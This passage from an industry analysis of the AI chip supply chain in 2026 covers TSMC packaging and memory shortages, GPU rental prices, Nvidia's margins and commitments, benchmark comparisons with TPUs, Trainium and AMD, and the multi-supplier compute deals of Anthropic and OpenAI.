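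If Google moves some TPUs to EMIB, that frees packaging capacity at TSMC for Nvidia's GPUs, so more accelerators can be made in total. That would pass the total test if there were also enough memory and wafers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed the competition on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), saying that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and that more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell wafers.

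The benefit will mostly come after 2026. In July, Intel was preparing for customers' production in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. In October, Wei hinted that TSMC would help those customers if they could not get enough packaging from Intel. If many of them needed that help, they would again be waiting for CoWoS.

Wafers are harder to get elsewhere. Samsung makes chips for Tesla and has begun supplying Nvidia's data-centre business, but Samsung and Intel are both behind TSMC at 3 nm. Companies also settle most chip designs one to three years before production, so they can't move a finished design to another foundry when TSMC is full.

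### Which part is scarcest, and whether power comes first

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought that 3 nm wafers were the main bottleneck and that the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing. Wei's remark in July suggests that the packaging shortage had worsened again, or had never eased as much as they thought. According to Chen, 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply by September. In October, TSMC said demand for CoWoS was still strong.

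Memory will probably stay scarce the longest. TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to begin easing slightly by 2027, but it expects HBM suppliers to keep their pricing power throughout that year. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) reported in November that memory shortages may last through 2030.

Prices are a poor guide to whether memory or wafers are scarcer. Memory makers charge as much as buyers will pay. Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. TSMC instead limits how many wafers each customer gets, so wafers can be just as scarce as memory even if their price rises less.

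Electric power does not seem to be the first limit for the industry as a whole. In January 2026 Wei said that cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and now saw TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. This is a chip seller's account of what its customers said, but CNAS also considered chips the tightest constraint in 2026. Memory prices also suggest that power is not the first limit, because most buyers would have little reason to pay twice as much for memory if they could not power more accelerators.

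Power can still delay particular sites. Wei said in July that TSMC checks the progress of data centres, including their buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. If chip production grows quickly in 2027 and 2028, power could become the main constraint again.

### Whether rival orders pay for new factories

The displacement argument takes supply as fixed, but over several years orders for TPUs and Trainium may also lead to more factories.

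Suppliers are adding capacity. TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and kept that plan in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It has about 20 factories under construction, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once the node reached its target, but it made an exception for 3 nm because of demand from AI, according to UDN's *供不應求 台積電3奈米全球大擴產 衝刺先進封裝*.

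The new capacity will arrive slowly. When TSMC announced the 3 nm expansion in April 2026, it expected a new factory in Tainan, Taiwan, to start production in the first half of 2027. One in Arizona should follow in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). UDN's *TrendForce：明年記憶體市況分化 DRAM 供給持續吃緊、NAND 轉趨寬鬆* (2026) reports that most new DRAM factories will begin processing large numbers of wafers in late 2027 and won't add much output until 2028. An order that prompted expansion in early 2026 would therefore add little supply until 2027 at the earliest, and probably little memory until 2028.

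It is harder to say how much of this expansion depends on Nvidia's rivals. Without TPUs, Google would presumably have ordered more GPUs, and TSMC would have faced much of the same demand. TSMC would probably have known about that demand, because it asks both cloud companies and the chip designers that place the orders about their needs.

Having several large customers could still make TSMC more willing to invest, since it would depend less on Nvidia. But Wei told an analyst in July that TSMC's growing reliance on a few customers was not a concern. He seems to worry more about inflated forecasts, and said of customers' honest estimates that "all the truth together is not a truth". A lab inflates forecasts further when it reserves both TPUs and GPUs because it isn't sure of getting either.

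Rival chips are more likely to add to supply when they bring a supplier money it would not otherwise receive. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and their lithography machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). If Google or Amazon is among them, its chip programme may lead SK Hynix to add memory production sooner than it would have alone. Overall, rival chips probably raise supply after about two years, but by less than their share of orders suggests.

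### Rental prices and waiting times

The price of renting an H100 rose through much of 2026. Most customers rent under contracts with private prices, so SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) relies on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies. It puts a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a 38 percent increase. According to data in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), the hourly price was just under $2 at the start of 2026 and nearly $3 by August.

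Two reports on another dataset, from Ornn Data, give different figures for the rise. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report, gives 54 percent. The Russian report's figures for different GPUs run from 9 to 143 percent. Asianet Newsable gives the same range for how far rents exceeded what normal depreciation would predict, so the Russian figures may measure that excess rather than the rise in rents. The 35 percent figure for the H100 is probably safer.

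The Ornn data also show H100 rents falling as much as 23 percent below their January level in the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis found contract prices rising. The two sources may cover different kinds of rental. SemiAnalysis also helps clients find GPUs, so it may hear most from buyers who are struggling to get them.

Advertised prices have risen more slowly. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median for a group that includes the H100, H200 and older A100 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but much of that increase may come from a change in the chips on offer, since the group includes the B200, which only began shipping in late 2024.

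We can't tell from GPU rents which part is scarce, because a customer pays for the chip, the building and the electricity together, and a shortage of any of these would raise the price. Some of the increase in rents in early 2026 started with memory. When memory prices rose, server makers raised their own prices even further, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which reduced the supply of GPUs for rent.

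For many customers, availability was a bigger problem than price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. The wait for new Blackwell systems stretched into June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI labs were also renewing their leases on old H100 clusters, some through 2028, so those chips did not return to the market when newer ones arrived.

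## Why Nvidia still leads

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Vera Rubin, its newest system, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent, so products that sold for $100 cost it about $25 to make. Google and Amazon have chips that can often do the same work more cheaply, but this competition has not stopped Nvidia's growth or forced its prices down.

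### Paying for parts years ahead

By the end of October, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion for parts and manufacturing capacity. That was up from $279 billion three months earlier and, according to Boardroom Alpha, from $50.3 billion a year earlier. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), which draws on the finance chief's written commentary, attributes the latest increase mainly to long-term memory contracts.

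About $203 billion of the total falls in Nvidia's fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75 percent that year, to roughly $740 billion, with a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent. Making the products behind that revenue would cost a little over $200 billion. Nvidia therefore seems to have ordered nearly everything it needs for the year before the year begins. The match is only approximate, because some of those parts will go into chips that Nvidia sells later.

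Suppliers like such contracts because a new memory factory is a bad investment if the customer disappears. A promise to buy for several years moves much of that risk to Nvidia, whose net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter makes the promise credible. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said suppliers could "take it to the bank", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*. Nvidia may also pay in advance to help suppliers expand. It has agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging firm Amkor. Kinsus, which makes the boards beneath the chips, plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold.

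Supply now seems to limit Nvidia's sales. In August its customers' forecasts implied that demand would double in the next year, but Huang said the company could confidently deliver only 70 percent growth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). Nvidia raised that figure to 75 percent in November, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity.

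Rivals sign long contracts too, and Alphabet's total purchase commitments are larger than Nvidia's, though they cover much besides chips. Long contracts are also risky, because Nvidia would still owe its suppliers the money if demand for AI fell.

Nvidia has begun to secure buildings in a similar way. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. With some exceptions, the campus will hold only Nvidia equipment. The first part of the guarantee does not take effect until Nvidia's fiscal year 2029.

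### Buyers with no chip of their own

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter. Other customers, including smaller cloud companies, manufacturers and ordinary businesses, bought $47.5 billion, or 44 percent of the total. Their purchases grew by 195 percent in a year, compared with 71 percent for the hyperscalers.

Few of Nvidia's customers other than the hyperscalers could design an accelerator or order enough units to make one worthwhile. They could rent TPUs or Trainium chips instead, but customers have already reserved most of those. So even if every hyperscaler stopped buying GPUs, Nvidia's quarterly sales would still be more than twice the $21.7 billion in AI chip and networking sales that Broadcom forecast for one quarter.

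GPUs are also less risky for a small cloud company because, if a tenant leaves, the next one probably has software that already runs on them. Nvidia helps these companies through agreements worth $32 billion, under which it sells them hardware and takes a share of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum.

### What leaving CUDA involves

Most AI developers write in PyTorch and never write CUDA code. PyTorch calls kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. Nvidia and outside developers have spent years tuning kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. A team that moves a model to another chip needs a replacement for each kernel the model uses.

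Developers moving a model to another chip must first get it to compile. On Trainium, this used to require adding special commands throughout the training code. With TorchNeuron, Amazon's newer software, they in principle only have to change the word "cuda" to "neuron". In *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) describe trying TorchNeuron for several weeks. They liked it but ran into several bugs and called it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

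A model may run on a chip but run slowly until engineers tune its software. Google tuned the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 for its TPU v7 by reusing existing kernels and concentrating on the new parts of the model. Between April and June 2026, this made the model about 3.1 times as fast on jobs that mostly generate text and 4.7 times as fast on jobs that mostly read prompts. At April's speeds, the same work would have needed three to five times as many chips.

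Much of this tuning consists of small savings that add up. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) describe how Google's engineers merged two exchanges of data between chips into one. This saved about 80 microseconds in each of 58 layers of DeepSeek-V3, or about 4.6 milliseconds each time the model runs. That is nearly half of the 10 milliseconds available per token when a system generates 100 tokens a second for each user, one at a time.

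The team also has to check that the model still gives good answers. Chips round numbers as they go, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and the small differences build up over the model's many layers. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found accuracy varying by up to 9 percent, partly because of the hardware.

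Other problems don't show up in a chip's specifications and appear only when many chips serve many users. AI agents build up long histories, and a server can move some of this data from the GPU's memory to cheaper memory nearby. AMD's software long lacked a function for copying many pieces of data at once, so its GPUs had to copy them one at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*. None of AMD's best results with the MiniMax M3 model used the cheaper memory.

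Such errors can also go unnoticed. Developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, found that one way of moving stored text between chips put some of it in the wrong place. In a test with 127,500 tokens of shared text, the model retrieved only 2 of 128 hidden facts before the fix and all 128 after it. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) point out in *AgentX* that a speed test would have missed the problem.

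Developers tune new models for Nvidia's chips first because most users have those chips, and users buy them partly because new models run well on them. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the developers of SGLang and the similar program vLLM concentrate their launch-day support on Nvidia. Even Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs run Kimi K3 badly because nobody has written the kernels they need, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

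Some developers also design their models around Nvidia's hardware. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, explains in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that DeepSeek chose the shape of its sub-networks to suit Hopper, and that TPUs run them poorly. He argues that Nvidia's software advantage never really came from CUDA. If he is right, a perfect translator from CUDA to other chips would remove only some of the obstacles to switching.

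AI is making it easier to switch away from Nvidia. AI coding agents are well suited to writing kernels because a program can automatically check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. Chen and Patel credit such agents with helping Amazon's team make rapid progress. Nvidia uses them too, but its rivals probably have more to gain, since they have more missing or badly tuned kernels. AI can't yet remove the need to test a ported model on thousands of real chips, which are scarce.

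### Seventy-two GPUs in a rack

Nvidia's NVLink connects 72 GPUs in one rack through switches, so any GPU can send data to any other without passing it through neighbouring GPUs. This suits mixture-of-experts models.

A rack also has enough memory for very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A server with eight B200s has about 1.44 terabytes of memory, so the weights would leave almost no room for users' conversations. A GB300 rack has about 20.7 terabytes.

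Google's TPU pods connect up to 9,216 chips, far more than the 72 in an Nvidia rack, though less directly. Nvidia's customers have to use a slower network beyond one rack, so Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to benefit with large models that engineers can spread over more than 72 chips.

With smaller models, the rack may not be worth its extra cost. Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary eight-GPU servers running MiniMax M3 processed more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's racks. The program that assigned requests to GPUs could not always keep up in a rack, and nobody had tuned kernels for spreading the model over so many chips.

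Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, also suggest that the rack adds little when only total output matters. Participants run the same models, have to reach a set accuracy, and report their speed. Based on our calculations from Nvidia's table of its results, GB300 racks produced about 1.5 percent less output per GPU than eight-GPU B300 servers with DeepSeek R1, 4 percent more with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and 10 percent more with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Racks are more useful when many users each want quick answers from a large model. Nvidia's table doesn't include any competitors, so we can't use it to compare the racks with TPUs or Trainium.

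Amazon built Trainium to avoid Nvidia's prices, but Nvidia may still earn some money from it, because Amazon plans to use Nvidia's NVLink interconnect with some future versions (Jander 2025, *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3*).

### A new generation every year

Nvidia began shipping the B200 in late 2024, the B300 in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. A rival that takes two years to match one of these chips will then face a newer one. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 27 November 2026) reported that Trainium3 had better performance per dollar than every other chip in its test except Vera Rubin, which Nvidia had started shipping in volume only the quarter before.

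However, most of Nvidia's customers were still getting older chips. Vera Rubin made up less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter. Nvidia is also no longer the only company releasing new chips at this pace, since Amazon launched Trainium3 a year after Trainium2.

Nvidia may be better at getting new systems into use quickly. It says hyperscalers took about a month to put Vera Rubin into production, half the time its previous generation took. A customer that is short of computing power gains a lot from an extra month of use.

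### How the chips compare in independent tests

The broadest public comparison is InferenceX, an open-source benchmark from SemiAnalysis. Its agent test, AgentX, replays 393 coding sessions that the firm's staff ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis varies the number of simultaneous users and measures how quickly each gets an answer and how many tokens the chip processes. It then divides the number of tokens by its own estimate of the chip's total cost, including electricity and the building.

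The table shows selected results from August to November 2026. All compare performance per dollar, and all except the September result come from AgentX.

| Month | Rival chip | Model | Result against Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | AMD MI355X | GLM-5.3 | Nvidia up to 5 times as good with SGLang; AMD ahead of the GB300 in places with its own software |
| August | AMD MI355X | Kimi K3 | AMD ahead of the GB300 for responses that take 40 to 60 seconds |
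| September | TPU v7 | Qwen3.5, 8-bit | TPU cost 18% less than the B200 and 34% less than the B300 at 100 tokens a second per user |
| November | TPU v7 | GLM-5.2 | TPU 1.2 to 2.7 times as good as the B200 and B300 at 8 bits; Nvidia ahead at 4 bits |
| November | TPU v7 | Kimi K3 | TPU close to the GB300 and 1.15 to 2.5 times as good as the B200 and B300 |
| November | Trainium3 | GLM-5.3, 4-bit | Trainium3 ahead of the GB300 but behind Vera Rubin |

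In August Nvidia beat AMD on most models, but by November Google and Amazon had chips that matched or beat Blackwell on cost. Nvidia had advertised in November 2025 that Blackwell performed best in an earlier version of the benchmark (NVIDIA, 2025), but there were no results for the TPU v7 or Trainium3 at the time.

Which chip performs better can depend on the number format. TPU v7 has no special hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia does better when the user accepts the small loss of accuracy from using 4 bits. Hardwareluxx's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 AMD responded to Nvidia's 4-bit results on the benchmark by saying that its MI355X was cheaper per token than the GB300 at 8 bits with one speed-up technique switched off.

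Higher throughput can also come with a longer wait for the first token. In the September test, the TPU processed 50 percent more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96 percent more than the B300 with 256 requests running at once. But users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, versus 2.4 seconds on the B300. Trainium3 also starts its answers more slowly than the GB300, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026).

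Rivals owe much of their success to low prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that Trainium3 has about 60 percent of the GB300's memory bandwidth but costs about 30 percent as much to own and run, according to iXBT's *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026). A company selling GLM-5.3's tokens at the standard price would keep 73.5 percent of its revenue as margin on Trainium3 and 53 percent on the GB300. This implies that each token costs about 44 percent less on Trainium3, though the estimate covers only one model at one speed.

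The world's total supply of computing power depends less on cost per token than on output from each scarce part, such as memory. In the September test with 256 requests, a TPU v7 processed 9,364 tokens a second and a B300 processed 8,925. The TPU has a third less memory, so it processed about 57 percent more tokens per gigabyte. But the requests were short and made little use of the B300's extra memory. With long agent sessions on DeepSeek V4, a B300 server held about 43 million tokens of history in GPU memory, and a B200 server held 22 million. The TPU's advantage per gigabyte would probably be much smaller in such sessions.

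SemiAnalysis tests only inference with models whose weights are public, so its results don't show how well any of these chips would train a new frontier model or run the private models of OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists TPUs, AMD's chips, OpenAI's in-house chip and Vera Rubin as part of the benchmark, but not Huawei's Ascend. Chip companies and their partners also tune the software for many of the tests, so an ordinary customer may get worse results.

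### What developers use

Ríos and colleagues looked for evidence of which chips trained the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that Nvidia has agreed to buy. Their program searched each model's description, research paper and code for terms such as "CUDA" and "Trainium". It found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41 percent, and no sign of any chip for more than 40 percent. Nvidia therefore accounts for at least 68 percent of the models with some evidence of the chips used.

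The method probably overstates Nvidia's share somewhat. A developer may mention CUDA because the finished model can run on it, and PyTorch uses the word "cuda" even for AMD's GPUs. A count of popular models also gives a small model the same weight as one that took thousands of chips to train.

Nvidia's lead is even larger in research papers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects from counts up to 1 June that Nvidia will account for 44,715 of 49,339 mentions of AI chips in papers in 2026, or 91 percent. Mentions of AMD's chips should nearly double, but only to 472. The Nvidia chip mentioned most often is still the A100, from 2020.

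Counts of chip mentions in papers are better evidence of which chips researchers know how to use than of where the computing power is, because the leading labs publish little about their best models. TPU mentions, for example, were on course to fall by 7 percent while Google was rapidly increasing its TPU shipments. Someone who learned on Nvidia's chips is more likely to choose them at their next job, and an employer that chooses them can hire from a larger pool of people who know how to use them.

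### Who could manage without Nvidia

Google trains and runs Gemini on TPUs, which shows that a company can build frontier models without Nvidia's chips. But Google designs the TPU and has worked on its software for more than a decade. Anthropic is a better example for other companies. It has committed to using more than a million TPUs, mainly for training, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Unlike most companies, though, it has engineers who can tune its models for a new chip.

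Nvidia's chips are convenient for a large lab, but the lab could partly replace them over a year or two if it could get enough of another chip. A company with a few hundred GPUs and no kernel engineers depends on Nvidia much more.

The world could not replace Nvidia quickly. Its chips provide about two-thirds of all AI computing power, and Google and Amazon have already sold or reserved most of what they can make. If Nvidia stopped production, its rivals could eventually use the memory, packaging and wafers that now go to Nvidia. But a chip takes months to make, and many buyers would then need to port their software.

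Nvidia also has a lot of room to cut prices. Its gross margin is about 75 percent, so it could halve its prices and still have a margin of 50 percent, which might close much of its cost gap with Google's TPU. After the TPU beat Nvidia's GB300 on Qwen3.5, Nvidia put engineers and AI agents to work on its software on nights and weekends, but the TPU still delivered 1.64 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's first new result, according to Shan and colleagues. To catch up through price alone, Nvidia would have to lower its customers' total costs by 39 percent.

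Nvidia has not yet needed to compete on price, and it plans to raise prices in 2027. In November an analyst asked whether it would accept lower margins to protect its share against in-house chips. Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive since Huang left on 12 November, largely avoided the question. While buyers take every chip they can get, a rival's lower cost per token increases that rival's profits but does little to reduce Nvidia's sales. A price cut by Nvidia would be one of the clearest signs that the shortage was ending.

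## How Anthropic and OpenAI buy several kinds of chip

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and it has ordered AMD's GPUs for 2027. OpenAI started almost entirely on Nvidia's chips. In February 2026 it released its first public model on other hardware, a small coding model running on chips from the start-up Cerebras (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*). OpenAI has since arranged to use AMD's GPUs, Trainium and a chip of its own, and it reportedly plans to buy TPUs as well.

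### How much computing power each lab had

Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity five leading labs used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Lab | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
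| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips among their labs, cloud customers and other products.

OpenAI relied almost entirely on Nvidia and had nearly 50 percent more computing power than Anthropic, but it also spent more. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on computing in 2025. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). At the end of the year, Anthropic had about 160,000 H100e for each billion dollars it had spent that year, and OpenAI had about 105,000.

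That fits with Trainium's low price. Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium chips, or about 670,000 H100e, which would be over half its capacity. But the comparison is rough, because the ranges are wide enough that there may be no difference, and a lab looks thriftier than it was if many of its chips arrived late in the year, as Anthropic's did. We can say only that OpenAI's larger budget probably mattered more than its choice of chips, and that cheaper chips probably let Anthropic buy more computing power with its smaller budget.

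### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic's filings for its 2026 stock-market listing show that it had promised its suppliers $895.4 billion as of 2 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), and $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The payments run until 2045, and about $213.8 billion of the earlier total depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits.

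The table combines the companies' announcements with the amounts in the filings. Most of the contract terms come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Anthropic has signed all of these agreements.

| Supplier | Chips | Announced size | First delivery | Amount in the filings | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Up to 1 million chips, over 1 GW (October 2025); more in April 2026 | 2026 | At least $121.3 billion to 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
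| Broadcom | TPU | About 3.5 GW (April 2026) | Some in 2026, most from 2027 | About $161.2 billion in five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | Up to 5 GW (April 2026) | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | At least $110 billion to 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | 300 MW (May 2026), later expanded | May 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
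| Microsoft | Nvidia | $30 billion (November 2025), later raised | November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion to 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | – | Up to $44.6 billion into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia | – | – | About $41.3 billion into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure a building |
| AMD | MI450 | – | 2027 | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

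If all of the first million TPUs are TPU v7s, they will provide 2.3 million H100e, almost twice the computing power Anthropic used in December 2025.

Broadcom's securities filing gives 3.5 gigawatts for the April 2026 TPU agreement, according to Verdict, while Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives 5 gigawatts for Google and Broadcom together. Google Cloud (2026) said that part of the capacity would come through its own cloud and part through Broadcom, so the other 1.5 gigawatts is probably the part from Google's cloud.

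The amounts in the table add up to about $664 billion. TPUs account for 43 percent, Nvidia's chips for 38 percent, Amazon for 17 percent and AMD for 3 percent. These shares are only a rough guide to computing power, because the amounts mix minimum and maximum payments, the Amazon contract may include some Nvidia GPUs, and the Broadcom leases cover equipment but not the building that houses it. Anthropic's total also excludes another $125–150 billion of TPUs that it expects to take between 2028 and 2031.

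Anthropic's firmest commitments are for chips not made by Nvidia. It has to pay Google, Broadcom and Amazon for years whatever happens, but it can cancel the SpaceX contract, its largest block of Nvidia capacity, at short notice.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so less is public about the terms of its chip deals. The 2025 entries below come from Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) and Tamindir's *OpenAI rakibinin Kapısını Çaldı* (2026), a Turkish summary of those deals.

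| Date | Supplier | Chips and size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nvidia | 10 GW | Letter of intent |
| October 2025 | AMD | 6 GW | Signed |
| October 2025 | Broadcom | 10 GW of OpenAI's own chips | Agreed; first deployment planned by the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | Amazon | $38 billion of AWS capacity over seven years | Signed |
| 2026 | Amazon | About 2 GW of Trainium | Signed; from 2027 |
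| October 2026 | Google | TPUs, quantity unknown | Reported plan |
| November 2026 | TensorWave | 457 MW of AMD's MI455X over six years | Announced |

OpenAI also has cloud contracts worth $250 billion with Microsoft and $300 billion with Oracle, which don't commit it publicly to a particular chip.

The Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Trainium entries add up to 28 gigawatts, about 15 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Companies other than Nvidia would supply nearly two-thirds of that. But the suppliers will take years to deliver so much, and the largest Nvidia figure comes from a letter of intent, so the list is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what it will have.

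The TPU plan is the least certain. OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025 but said then that it was only testing them. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI intended to buy some, but it had not settled the terms with Google.

AMD matters to both labs because its Instinct GPUs are the closest substitute for Nvidia's. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is open-source, and PyTorch programs written for Nvidia's GPUs often run on it with few changes. Getting them to run fast has been harder, as AMD's mixed results in SemiAnalysis's tests show. AMD's new MI450 series comes in a rack called Helios, which links 72 GPUs, the same number as Nvidia's racks.

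AMD supplied only about 5 percent of new computing capacity at the end of 2025, so 6 gigawatts for one customer would be a large increase. A first sign of delivery is an agreement for the cloud company TensorWave to provide OpenAI with MI455X chips, a version of the MI450 (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Anthropic's order is smaller, since $20 billion would buy between half and three-quarters of a gigawatt at $26–40 billion per gigawatt, the range of prices quoted for TPU and Vera Rubin systems.

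### Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI announced its first in-house chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a manufacturable chip, and the electronics company Celestica works on the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on a 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Jalapeño is only for inference, so OpenAI still needs other companies' chips to train its models.

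OpenAI (2026) says the work took nine months from initial design to plans ready for manufacturing. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months because they start from the hiring of the team, but either is very quick for a first chip.

Jalapeño is designed to reduce the time its arithmetic units spend waiting for data, both when the chip processes a prompt and when it generates the answer. Programmers decide exactly where each piece of data is stored, including the text of a conversation, and can keep it close to the cores that need it. A network connects enough chips to hold a whole model.

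In August OpenAI tested Jalapeño with SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports the results per kilowatt of rated chip power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, the GB200 at 1,200 and the GB300 at 1,400. Multiplying each result by the chip's rating in kilowatts gives its output per chip, and the comparison on that measure is quite different.

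| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño's peak output per kilowatt (Nvidia = 1) | Jalapeño's peak output per chip (Nvidia = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

Jalapeño is clearly better than Blackwell if electricity is the limit, but if chips are, its advantage on the two larger models may disappear, depending on how much memory and silicon each Jalapeño uses. It is also much faster for a single user, generating up to 700 tokens a second with DeepSeek R1, compared with 169 on the GB300. That should help with agents, which have to finish many steps in a row. But OpenAI chose to compare Jalapeño with Blackwell when Nvidia was about to start shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, in volume.

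Jalapeño adds little computing power in 2026. OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems running by year-end, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). In June, Broadcom's Hock Tan expected the deployment to exceed 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, according to Inc. Russia, though the companies had not yet agreed how to finance it. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported in December that OpenAI was discussing a site with about 300 megawatts of the chips. If half of that power reaches the chips themselves, the site would hold about 210,000 of them.

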